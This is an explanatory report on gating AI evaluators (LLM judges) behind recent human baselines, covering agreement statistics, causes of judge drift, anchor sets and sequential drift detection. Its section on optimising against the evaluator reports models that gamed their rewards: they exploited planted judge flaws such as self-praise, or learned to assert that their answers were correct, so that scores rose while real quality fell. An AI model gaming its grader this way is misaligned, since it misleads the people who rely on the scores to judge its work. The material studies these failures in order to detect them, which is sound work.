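# Requiring a recent human baseline before an AI evaluator may be used

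## What the rule requires and what it is meant to prevent

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges or scores someone else's work, such as a student essay, a medical image or another AI system's answer. When the evaluator is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, engineers usually call it an LLM judge. It receives the item and a rubric (written marking criteria) and returns a pass, a fail or a number. That result may then decide a mark, hold back a new version of a product, or be used to train another model.

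As a safeguard, an organisation may use its AI evaluator only while it holds a human baseline that is recent enough and that the evaluator passed. A human baseline is a set of verdicts that people reach without seeing the AI's verdicts, and then use to measure the evaluator. A gate enforces the rule by blocking the evaluator when there is no valid baseline, so the grading has to happen some other way.

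Organisations rely on AI evaluators mainly because human grading is slow. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, used trained annotators to score 242 customer-service conversations conducted by AI voice agents. Annotators covered 10 to 15 cases in a working day of about six hours, or roughly 24 to 36 minutes per case. Another reason is consistency, since one AI evaluator can apply the same criteria to many models (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*).

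A hypothetical company uses an AI evaluator to grade 100,000 answers a month. To check the evaluator, it buys 300 human verdicts at 20 dollars each, so each check costs 6,000 dollars and covers 0.3 percent of a month's answers. At the pace Singh and colleagues report, 20 dollars a verdict comes to 33 to 50 dollars an hour. Having people grade every answer would cost 2 million dollars a month and require between 300 and 500 graders.

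Scalable oversight is the use of AI to help people supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check alone. There may be too much work to check, as with the 100,000 answers, or the work itself can be too difficult for the person grading it, as with a long proof or a large software change. A human baseline deals directly only with volume, because it presupposes that a competent person can tell a good answer from a bad one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit by treating human evaluation as the ground truth.

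The rule is meant to guard against drift, a change over time in how well the evaluator's verdicts match the intended human standard, whatever the cause. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the similar term "judge drift" more narrowly, for a judge that stays fixed while the cases it grades change. *Who Drifted* (2026) deals with a judge that itself changes, for instance because its provider has updated the underlying model without notice. In either case, the company may see nothing unusual. The evaluator keeps returning 100,000 verdicts a month in the same format, and a rising pass rate looks the same whether the answers have improved or the evaluator has become lenient. The company needs verdicts from outside the system to tell which has happened.

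### The parts of the rule

For the invented company, the rule comes to this:

1. The company draws 300 answers for people to grade. In a fresh sample, the answers come from current work and people grade them anew. The alternative is an anchor set: fixed items with stored human verdicts, which the current evaluator scores again and again. Because nothing in an anchor set changes, any movement in its scores must come from the evaluator, as *Who Drifted* points out. For the same reason an anchor set cannot register a change in the incoming work.
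2. Graders who know the subject apply the rubric without seeing what the evaluator decided.
3. The company sets a pass mark before it sees any results. This is the level of agreement with people that the evaluator must be shown to reach, with a stated confidence. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) offers a correlation above 0.7 as an example for evaluators that give continuous scores.
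4. A passed baseline has an expiry, a date after which it no longer permits use. Quarterly expiry would cost this company 24,000 dollars a year in human verdicts, monthly expiry 72,000.
5. Change triggers end a baseline's validity before its expiry. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, would repeat the calibration of a judge whenever the domain, the rubric, the response format or the model generation changes.
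6. A fallback says who or what grades while the gate is shut. One day's closure leaves about 3,300 answers waiting. After a failed check there is also a look-back, a review of the verdicts issued since the last passed one.

Organisations can easily neglect the fallback. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, ran its own evaluation of racial bias in AI housing recommendations and found that the risk of the provider withdrawing its judge model was a significant operational problem. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) therefore asks for documented contingency procedures for replacing a judge. A replacement judge would also be a change trigger under the rule, so the company would need human graders when it lost its automated judge.

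Under the gating rule, the "human baseline" is a set of grades that people give to the AI system's answers, for comparison with the evaluator's grades. Elsewhere in AI testing, the phrase usually means human performance on the task itself, and the International Network uses it in that sense. People sit the same test as the AI system, and their score helps readers judge whether the system's score of 10 percent is strong or weak. A model could outscore every human on the test even if the evaluator grading it agreed poorly with human graders.

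### Measuring agreement

Suppose the company's 300 verdicts come out as below. The proportions are those of a 100-item example that Jarmak works through.

| | People judge the answer good | People judge the answer bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluator passes it | 255 | 15 | 270 |
| AI evaluator fails it | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 270 | 30 | 300 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match. Here they match on 255 plus 15 of the 300 items, or 90 percent. An evaluator that passed everything without reading it would also agree with people 90 percent of the time, because 90 percent of the items are good.

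Sensitivity is the share of good items the evaluator passes, here 255 of 270, or 94 percent. Specificity is the share of bad items it fails, here 15 of 30, or 50 percent. Jarmak counts a defect as the positive case, so her "true-positive rate" is what this report calls specificity. If the sample is typical, about 10,000 of the month's answers are bad, and the evaluator passes about 5,000 of them. It also rejects about 5,000 good ones. The two errors cancel in the total, so the company's reported pass rate of 90 percent is correct even though the evaluator passes half the bad answers.

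Cohen's kappa is a single number that discounts the agreement two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes an item:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

The people and the evaluator each pass 90 percent of items. If they graded independently at those rates, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of items. Their actual agreement is 90 percent, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the evaluator that passes everything.

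Kappa is less likely to mislead than raw agreement, but it also changes with the mix of items. If the true share of good answers falls from 90 to 80 percent while the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, raw agreement drops to 86 percent and kappa rises to 0.50. The evaluator then looks worse by raw agreement and better by kappa, although its error rates have not changed, so Jarmak warns against comparing kappa values from samples with different mixes.

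A single figure across all criteria can also mislead. In the telecom conversations that Singh and colleagues studied, people and AI judges gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns, but on two safety measures the human scores were three to six times the judges' scores.

### Re-grading, calibration and recertification

In practice the human check takes one of three forms, and they protect against different things.

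Periodic human re-grading follows a fixed schedule. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a deployed version close in size to the running example. Each week, people label about 300 machine-written explanations that an AI judge has vetted. The team then checks whether the judge's agreement with those labels falls within an acceptance band based on how much the human raters differ among themselves. A result outside the band leads to re-tuning. The judge stayed inside the band every week of a large online trial. The weekly labeling was still useful because reviewers kept finding failure patterns, including gaps in the rubric, that the agreement scores did not necessarily reflect.

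Calibration against a human-labelled sample uses the human verdicts to correct the evaluator's totals. If *p* is the share of answers the evaluator passes, the estimator that Lee and colleagues adopt for the true share of good answers is

$$\frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

When the true share of good answers falls to 80 percent, the company's evaluator reports a pass rate of 85.6 percent, which hides more than half of the decline. The formula recovers the 80 percent, but it doesn't identify which answers the evaluator misjudged, and it depends on previously measured error rates. If specificity has since fallen from 50 to 30 percent, the evaluator reports 89.6 percent and the "corrected" figure is 89, nine points too high. This is perhaps the clearest argument for an expiry date, because correcting a figure with an old calibration can make it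 look trustworthy when it is still wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also starts from a small human-labelled set, but uses it to certify that the model under test fails less often than a safety threshold allows, treating the judge only as an instrument with known flaws.

Events such as model updates trigger recertification. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends locking the judge model's version and validating any update against the full test suite before release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* calls for re-validation whenever the provider updates the model. This works when someone knows about the update, but it does not protect against silent updates or the kind of drift in *PromptOps*, where the judge never changes.

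A full gate takes something from each: an expiry from periodic re-grading, change triggers from recertification, and measured error rates from calibration.

### A gate, a monitor and a signature

A monitor and a gate can use the same 300 verdicts and the same pass mark, but they respond differently to a failure. Under monitoring, a bad result alerts someone, who may investigate, re-tune the evaluator or wait, and the evaluator's verdicts keep taking effect in the meantime. A gate stops the verdicts from taking effect until a new baseline passes. The two differ just as much when nobody runs the check, because a monitor with no new data may raise no alarm, while a gate blocks the verdicts automatically once the baseline expires.

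Jarmak makes this distinction for human review in general. An advisory review can record a rejection and still leave the rejected action available, whereas an effective gate connects the decision to a point of enforcement. Two of her own systems show how new the practice is. One blocks a pair of AI judges unless they meet thresholds for agreement and kappa that she fixed in advance, but it has run only on replayed test data. The other has a calibration gate that remains unmet because the human-labelled material it requires does not exist yet. The recommendation-explanation system combines monitoring of the judge in service with a manual gate that any revised rubric must pass.

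Requiring a person to approve each decision is much more demanding than requiring a recent human baseline. England's exam regulator imposes something close to it. Ofqual (2024) told the organisations that award school and vocational qualifications that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, partly because marking decisions require human judgement and partly because AI marking may be biased, inaccurate and opaque. That ban applies even if the AI passes a check on 300 scripts, whereas a baseline rule would then let it mark alone until the baseline expired.

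### Whether anyone requires it

The rule combines practices from several fields, and no established standard contains all of it. Medical laboratory law is a model for stopping work after a failed check, and exam programmes such as the one in Texas have people rescore a share of machine-scored answers. Survey statistics and machine learning supply the error rates and the corrections. Combining these into a condition for using AI evaluators is a proposal, and as of December 2026 no regulator or standards body appears to have adopted it.

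The closest thing to an official position is the guidance of the International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance advises evaluators to validate an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample and to use automated evaluation "alongside periodic human review". It sets no expiry for the validation and no consequence for failing it. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft, as preliminary practices for voluntary adoption. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a later NIST draft, which was open for comment until October, as a method for organisations to build their own assessments.

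Research proposals focus more on disclosure than on enforcement. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes that users of LLM judges document how they tested the judge's scores. One common method is to measure how well the scores correlate with human judgement. Among 36 healthcare studies that used people to check an LLM judge, the MedJUDGE review found a median of three human validators, which it considered too few for stable estimates of reliability.

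In England, Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reports the regulator's statement that its approach "remains the same". Ofqual has not ruled out a larger role for AI. In the working paper *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson (2026) considers arrangements in which people second-mark some or all AI-marked scripts. Williamson says that agreement with human marks is not sufficient evidence of validity, and leaves open how much human involvement would be enough for accountability. As far as public documents show, no leading AI laboratory has committed to shutting off an AI evaluator when its human baseline expires.

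## How an AI evaluator comes to disagree with people

How often an AI evaluator agrees with its human graders depends on which items arrive, what verdict the evaluator gives each one, and what verdict people give it. Write *x* for an item, *y* for the human verdict on it and *f(x)* for the evaluator's verdict. The expected rate of agreement is

$$A = \sum_x P(x)\,P\big(y = f(x) \mid x\big)$$

Here *P(x)* is the share of the work made up of items like *x*, and the second factor is the probability that a human grader agrees with the evaluator's verdict on such an item. So agreement can change because the evaluator, the work, or the human verdicts change. The work can change by itself or because someone is tuning it to score well, and human verdicts can change because the standard or the graders have changed.

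Statisticians have names for some of these movements:

- Covariate shift: *P(x)* changes and *P(y | x)* does not. Different items arrive, but people would judge any given item as before.
- Label shift: *P(y)* changes and *P(x | y)* does not. Bad answers become more or less common, but they are bad in the same ways as before.
- Concept drift: *P(y | x)* changes. People now give the same item a different verdict.

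None of the three describes a change in *f* itself.

### The evaluator changes

An organisation changes its evaluator when it moves to a new version of the judge model or edits the prompt.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of an older and a newer model, and in every pair the two differed in severity, meaning how harshly they marked on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally able year groups would have recorded a fall of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, caused entirely by the change of model.

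Agreement with the human marks clearly changed in four of the five pairs, rising in two and falling in two, so anyone who re-measured it would have had a good chance of noticing. Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli had predicted a more worrying result, in which severity would shift while agreement stayed the same. The study reached every model through one cloud platform and could not separate the effects of new model weights from those of changes in the software that served them.

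Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, closed that gap by downloading fixed copies of three pairs of open-weight models and giving each the same prompt and the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three ways in which a new version can depart from the old one:

- The origin moves. Scores rise or fall together and the ranking survives, so recalibration is enough.
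- The order changes. Some items trade places, and no formula applied to the old scores can recover the new ones. The organisation has to score the items again.
- Resolution collapses. The evaluator gives nearly everything the same score, and the organisation should not use it.

The move from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly shifted scores as a whole, by about a third of a standard deviation towards leniency. Mistral Small 3.2 could no longer distinguish between most proposals. It gave 93 percent of 300 proposals an identical score, and 59 percent of the set that would have made the top 30 percent changed. Yet it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal and listed more defects in the flawed ones, so a manager who spot-checked the written reasons would probably have found nothing wrong.

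The newer Qwen and Gemma models separated clean proposals from flawed ones much better than their predecessors did. But even an upgrade that improves the evaluator can make the old human baseline useless, because that baseline was a measurement of the previous version.

Prompt edits can also change how an AI evaluator scores, even when they only tidy the wording. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the prompt, Mistral Small 3.2 regained some of the spread in its scores, while version 3.1 scored as before. Sunkavalli reworded the marking rubric in two languages and ranked the judges from most lenient to most severe before and after. The ranking barely changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order) but changed much more in English (0.56).

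Changes that a provider makes without telling anyone are harder to document. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly an evaluator's preferences steered an AI agent that adapts to the evaluator's scores. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as evaluator, the measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, with the same protocol and the same dated model name, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper describes a silent update as the only plausible explanation. A fault in the test set-up could also produce exact zeros, although the researchers report having verified the protocol and the endpoint. The anchor set in *Who Drifted* is meant to catch this kind of change.

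### The mix of work changes

Take an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and let π be the share of answers that people judge good. Then

$$A = 0.95\,\pi + 0.70\,(1 - \pi)$$

If an evaluator agrees with people on 95 percent of good answers and 70 percent of bad ones, its overall agreement is 90 percent (0.76 + 0.14) when 80 percent of answers are good, and 82.5 percent (0.475 + 0.35) when only half are. This drop is pure label shift, because the evaluator was always weaker on bad answers and now receives more of them.

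For the company that grades 100,000 answers a month, the damage is real even though the evaluator has not changed:

| | 80 percent good | 50 percent good |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 90% | 82.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Wrong verdicts | 10,000 | 17,500 |
| Answers passed | 82,000 | 62,500 |
| Bad answers among those passed | 6,000 (7%) | 15,000 (24%) |

The last row matters most to a customer who sees only the answers that pass. Almost a quarter of those answers are now bad, and kappa has hardly moved. Medicine has the same problem. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) warns that test sets enriched with diseased cases can show how well a system tells disease from health, but that their predictive values may not hold for the routine mix of patients.

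Label shift is the milder problem because it leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, so the correction that Lee and colleagues apply to the pass rate still works. Covariate shift can make that correction wrong. Suppose an evaluator is right on 95 percent of short answers and 75 percent of long ones. If long answers grow from 10 to 40 percent of the work, overall agreement falls from 93 to 87 percent, so the evaluator's average sensitivity, specificity or both must also fall. The old error rates then no longer match the current mix of answers. Real changes usually combine both kinds of shift. For example, a new version of a chatbot may give fewer bad answers but also new kinds of bad answers.

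When an evaluator gives numerical scores, a change in the quality of the work alone can make it look stricter or more lenient, even if the evaluator stays the same. Sunkavalli found that AI judges marked strong essays down more than weak ones, relative to human raters, on two of four sets of English school essays. The pattern was absent in another set and reversed in the last. Where the pattern holds, a stronger year group would make an unchanged judge seem to have become harsher.

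#### An experiment with a fixed judge model

*PromptOps* induces this kind of drift deliberately. It uses FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The researchers fed 500 conversation turns at a time to a judge, abruptly changed the distribution of human scores after item 214, and measured the average distance between the judge's scores and the human ones. They used two judge models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4. The judge model never changed, but at items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, an automatic procedure could rewrite the judge's prompt using the human scores so far. For comparison, a second judge kept its original prompt.

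The team tested twelve combinations of judge model and rewriting method. Just after the shift, all twelve lost part of their advantage over the original prompt, and some runs fell behind it. By the last stretch, all twelve were ahead again, though most by less than before the shift.

The worst result came from a method that rewrites only the scoring rubric, used with the GPT judge on one type of stream. Its median error was 0.36 points before the mix shifted and 1.10 just after. The next scheduled rewrite raised the error to 1.33, probably because half of its examples, and all the data it used to compare candidate prompts, came from before the shift. The rewrite after that lowered the error to 0.44. On the same streams, the published percentages imply that the untouched prompt's error fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6 when the mix changed. The new mix was therefore easier for the original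 judge, even though it raised the error of the judge that had been rewritten to fit the old mix.

So a shift in the mix does not necessarily reduce agreement, and frequent tuning to recent human verdicts can make an evaluator more fragile. The experiment's authors acknowledge that it used only one benchmark, short streams and three repetitions per condition. They also acknowledge that it relied on an accurate human score being available immediately for every item, but an organisation with such scores would not need an AI evaluator.

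#### Does performance decay with age alone?

People who argue that AI models decay often cite a figure of 91 percent. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which predates LLM judges. The researchers paired each of four standard prediction methods (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a small neural network) with each of 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. The datasets covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. The researchers chose only series without gaps or abrupt changes, and kept only pairs that predicted well at the start.

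For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time they trained the model on one year of data up to a random date, tested it on data from days, months or years later, and divided the later error by the error at training. They saw degradation in 91 percent of pairs. Some models worsened slowly. Others held steady for a year and then failed suddenly, or kept a low average error while their individual errors became more varied. On one dataset, one method stayed accurate for years while another failed, so whether a model degraded did not depend on the data alone.

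The study is good evidence that a model can deteriorate without any alarming change in its inputs, but it does not estimate how often AI evaluators drift. Its models learned numerical patterns from a single year of local records and predicted things that follow seasons and markets, such as tomorrow's temperature. An LLM judge, by contrast, learns from a vast body of text and applies written criteria to try to match a human opinion. The 91 percent figure also counts every pair that degraded, with no stated minimum amount, and the datasets were selected rather than sampled from a larger population.

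No later study appears to have done the equivalent for AI evaluators by freezing many of them and comparing each with new human verdicts over several years. The 2026 work isolates single causes instead. The judge of recommendation explanations stayed in its band throughout its trial, which is at least one counterexample to the idea that evaluators inevitably decay.

### The meaning of a good answer changes

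Sometimes the right verdict changes while the evaluator and the work stay the same. Suppose a retailer shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 over a weekend. A chatbot answer that promises 60 days was correct on Friday and is wrong on Monday, but an evaluator whose rubric still contains the old policy passes it on both days. This is concept drift in the strict sense. Yousef and colleagues note that in pathology the definitions for grading and staging tumours keep evolving, and both pathologists and algorithms have to adapt.

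Stored human verdicts go out of date along with the rubric. A perfect score against last year's verdicts may show only that the evaluator applies the same outdated standard.

Disagreement can also arise less obviously, while people are grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine industry practitioners built automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to pick out well-known entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria, marked outputs good or bad, and saw how well the candidate checks matched their marks. Their criteria kept changing as they worked, which the researchers call criteria drift.

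Participants added criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them started out requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities were. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One twice marked an output bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad.

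The researchers describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade, but need to grade to find out what their criteria are. In a human baseline of 300 verdicts, the first 50 may therefore reflect a different standard from the last 50. An evaluator could match either standard and still disagree with verdicts made under the other. However, the study was small, and each participant worked alone for at most 40 minutes on an unfamiliar task, making up criteria as they went. Trained graders with a settled rubric should drift less, but the researchers did not estimate how much less.

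### Someone optimises the graded system against the evaluator

Developers often use an evaluator's scores to improve the system it grades. They may train a model to earn higher scores, or generate many answers and keep the one that scores best. Both methods select for whatever the evaluator rewards, including its mistakes. Its agreement with people on ordinary answers is then a poor guide to its agreement on the answers this process eventually produces. The problem could compound if developers train a later evaluator on output that an earlier one approved.

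The classic measurement of this disagreement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model is an AI evaluator trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers that the large model had labelled. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

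At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let *d* measure how far the language model's answers have moved from where they started (formally, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original). For the method of keeping the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

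The constants α and β depend on features of the proxy, such as its size. The curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Beyond that point, the system is worse than the one the developers started with. For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, the formula was *R(d)* = *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

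Two mechanisms contribute, and the first is luck. If the proxy score is true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answers owe their scores partly to quality and partly to favorable errors. If quality and error vary equally, half of any apparent gain is real. Under these simple assumptions, luck slows progress but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the second mechanism, in which the language model produces answers unlike any that the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training examples, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

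They also considered collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the proxy during optimization. If α and β stay constant, doing this in *k* equal rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. This suggests that more rounds help, but that each additional round helps less. The result is an extrapolation from their formula, and they did not test it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and tested how much it helps to start with more comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the score were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 percent. Buying a larger human dataset at the start is therefore an expensive way to postpone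 the downturn.

#### Measurements on LLM judges

Gao's proxies were purpose-built reward models. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern with an LLM judge that scores answers against a rubric. They planted a flaw in the judge so that they would know exactly what the trained model was exploiting. The judge gave a bonus to any answer with a particular feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. They tested each of four such flaws with each of two training sets and recorded the score with and without the bonus.

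In six of the eight settings, the model found the flaw, and the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. This began as early as training step 68 and as late as step 478, and it began earlier where the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers. In the other two settings, the model had not found the flaw by the end of training.

The models trained with flawed judges also did worse on separate tests. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with an unflawed judge, and 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise. On a general benchmark that uses another language model to compare answers, some of the affected models' scores barely dropped, perhaps because that evaluator's biases were similar to the flawed judges'.

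Planting flaws makes for a clean experiment but doesn't show how often natural flaws cause trouble. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a case in which no flaw was planted. A model learned during training to assert that its answers were correct, and the judge rewarded the assertions. The answers averaged 0.83 on the training rubric and 0.42 when a language model regraded them with a prompt designed to catch such shortcuts.

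A stricter second grader may explain part of a gap measured once, but not curves that move apart. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. The paper therefore grades the model's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge every 20 steps and looks for divergence.

Better evaluators may delay the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against ordinary judges showed severe over-optimisation. When models were trained against judges that reason before scoring, their scores from a separate gold-standard judge rose along with their training scores. That gold standard was also a language model, so only human verdicts could show whether the later answers were better or just good at getting high scores from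 both judges.

This cause is especially hard for a rule based on expiry dates to catch, because a training run of a few hundred steps can begin and end between two quarterly checks. The pass rate improves throughout the run.

### The human graders change

The evaluator's agreement rate also changes when human grading changes. This can happen because new graders replace old ones, a supervisor gives informal guidance, tired graders stop reading closely, or people lose the skill through lack of practice. Sunkavalli notes that researchers in educational testing have studied changes in how severely people grade, which they call rater drift, for decades.

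The effect can be large. Suppose a stricter panel replaces the graders in the company's check of 300 answers and marks as bad 30 answers that the earlier graders had marked good. The evaluator, with its sensitivity of 94 percent, had passed about 28 of those 30. Agreement falls from 270 of 300 to about 244, or 81 percent, although the evaluator and the answers have not changed. Graders can also drift towards the evaluator, for instance if they have grown used to its verdicts. Agreement then rises even though the evaluator has not improved.

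Well-trained graders can give similar marks. On the English essays that Sunkavalli used, the average marks of the two trained raters differed by about 1 percent of the scoring range, while the AI judges were spread over 15 to 33 percent of it. These figures compare raters at one time, so they do not show whether either rater would have given the same marks a year later. The Brazilian essays cannot show this either, because the public dataset gives only one set of scores per essay and does not record who awarded them.

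A drifting panel and an intended change of standard look identical in the agreement formula, because both alter *P(y | x)*. If the organisation meant to become stricter, the evaluator is out of date. Otherwise, the graders have drifted, and re-tuning the evaluator to match them would spread their error to all 100,000 answers.

### How each cause arrives

The table shows how each cause would appear to an organisation that has no new human verdicts to consult.

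| Cause | Sudden or gradual | Visible or silent |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator changes | Sudden | Visible when the organisation changes the version or prompt; silent when the provider changes the model behind the same name |
| The mix of work changes | Either | New topics, languages or lengths are visible in the incoming work; a different share of good answers moves the pass rate, but so would a stricter or more lenient evaluator |
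| The meaning of a good answer changes | Sudden with a new policy; gradual when graders revise their criteria | Visible when someone publishes the new standard; otherwise silent |
| Someone optimises the graded system against the evaluator | Gradual at first, often fast once the system finds a flaw | The optimisation is visible, but its harm is silent because rising scores look like progress |
| The human graders change | Sudden when staff are replaced; gradual with habit or fatigue | Staff changes are visible if records identify the graders; changes in habit are silent |

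## Choosing what people re-grade

A gate can use an anchor set, a fresh sample or both. The anchor set isolates changes in the evaluator. A fresh sample can detect every kind of change, because current graders judge current work, but a drop in agreement does not show which kind occurred.

| What changes | Evaluator's scores on the anchor set | Agreement with people on a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
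| The evaluator's version or prompt | Move | Usually moves |
| The mix of work | Stay the same | May move |
| The meaning of a good answer | Stay the same | Moves once graders apply the new standard |
| The graded system, through optimisation against the evaluator | Stay the same | Falls |
| The human graders | Stay the same | Moves |

Suppose the company that grades 100,000 answers a month finds that agreement on fresh answers has dropped from 90 to 82 percent. If the anchor scores have not changed, restoring an older version of the evaluator is unlikely to help, and the company should look at the incoming answers, the rubric and the graders. If they have changed, the evaluator has changed, although something else may also have changed. A company with only an anchor set would miss every problem in the last four rows.

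The pass mark should therefore apply to the fresh sample, and the anchor set is best used to flag changes between checks. Cost also favors this arrangement. At 20 dollars a verdict, 200 anchors cost 4,000 dollars once, and re-scoring them then takes only calls to the AI, so the company can do it every day. A fresh sample of 300 costs 6,000 dollars each time.

### Catching a changed evaluator with anchors

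Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* (June 2026) works out in detail how to run an anchor set. It considers a team that uses an LLM judge to monitor an AI product and needs to know whether the product or the judge has changed when scores fall.

Li's construction has three steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 items that people have rated. The judge scores all of them, and the team records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings.
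2. After every fifth item of live work, the team picks one anchor at random and has the current judge score it again.
3. The team compares the new gaps with the recorded average.

This works even if the judge disagrees with people. If it has always scored the anchors 0.1 above the human ratings, then 0.1 is the baseline and only a departure from it counts. The human ratings cancel out when the averages are compared, because they are the same before and after. But they still make the gaps less noisy when the judge broadly follows human opinion, and they let the team see whether a changed judge has moved closer to the human ratings or further from them.

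#### The betting test

Constant checking makes it hard to tell a real shift from noise. A common method runs a z-test, a standard test for a difference in averages, on the most recent gaps after every new observation. Each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance grows with every test. Li found that this procedure raised a false alarm 75 percent of the time on streams where nothing had changed.

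Li replaces it with a test based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, before each re-scoring, that the gap will come out above its baseline. The gambler may use past gaps to decide how much to stake, but not the one about to arrive. After *n* re-scorings the gambler's wealth is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - g_0)\big)$$

Here *g<sub>i</sub>* is the new gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, *g*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline and λ<sub>i</sub> is the stake. If the judge has not changed, the gaps average out at the baseline, so the bets are fair and the wealth does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality (1939), a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100 times the starting money, however long the game lasts.

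Li runs ten such accounts, two for each of five scoring criteria (one for scores that are too high and one for scores that are too low), and raises the alarm when any account reaches 100 dollars. The chance of a false alarm across all ten is at most 10 percent. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid because this limit holds no matter how often anyone looks or when they stop.

A persistent shift makes the account grow quickly. If every gap were 0.1 above the baseline and the stake stayed at 1, the account would grow by 10 percent at each re-scoring and pass 100 dollars at the 49th. Real gaps are noisier, so detection takes longer.

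The betting test is for continuous monitoring. A company that re-scores its anchors only on a few fixed dates can use an ordinary test, corrected for the number of times it runs the test.

#### The guard window

A harsher judge lowers the scores of current work as well as the anchors, so it can set off the product alarm, sometimes before the anchor alarm. Li therefore adds a waiting period, the guard window, measured in items of live work. If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or within the window after it, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. If the anchor alarm comes later or never, the rule attributes the change to the product. A wider window delays any finding against the product but does not raise the 10 percent limit on false anchor alarms.

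#### Two real changes

Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge, using 1,498 chatbot answers that people had rated. Each run was a simulated stream of 1,200 items, with the change at item 300.

In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors detected the change in all 60 runs, though the paper's comparison with other methods implies 58, apparently because two alarms came before the change. Detection typically took about 500 items, or about 100 anchor re-scorings. A more conventional detector, tuned to keep false alarms rare, caught the change only 8 percent of the time.

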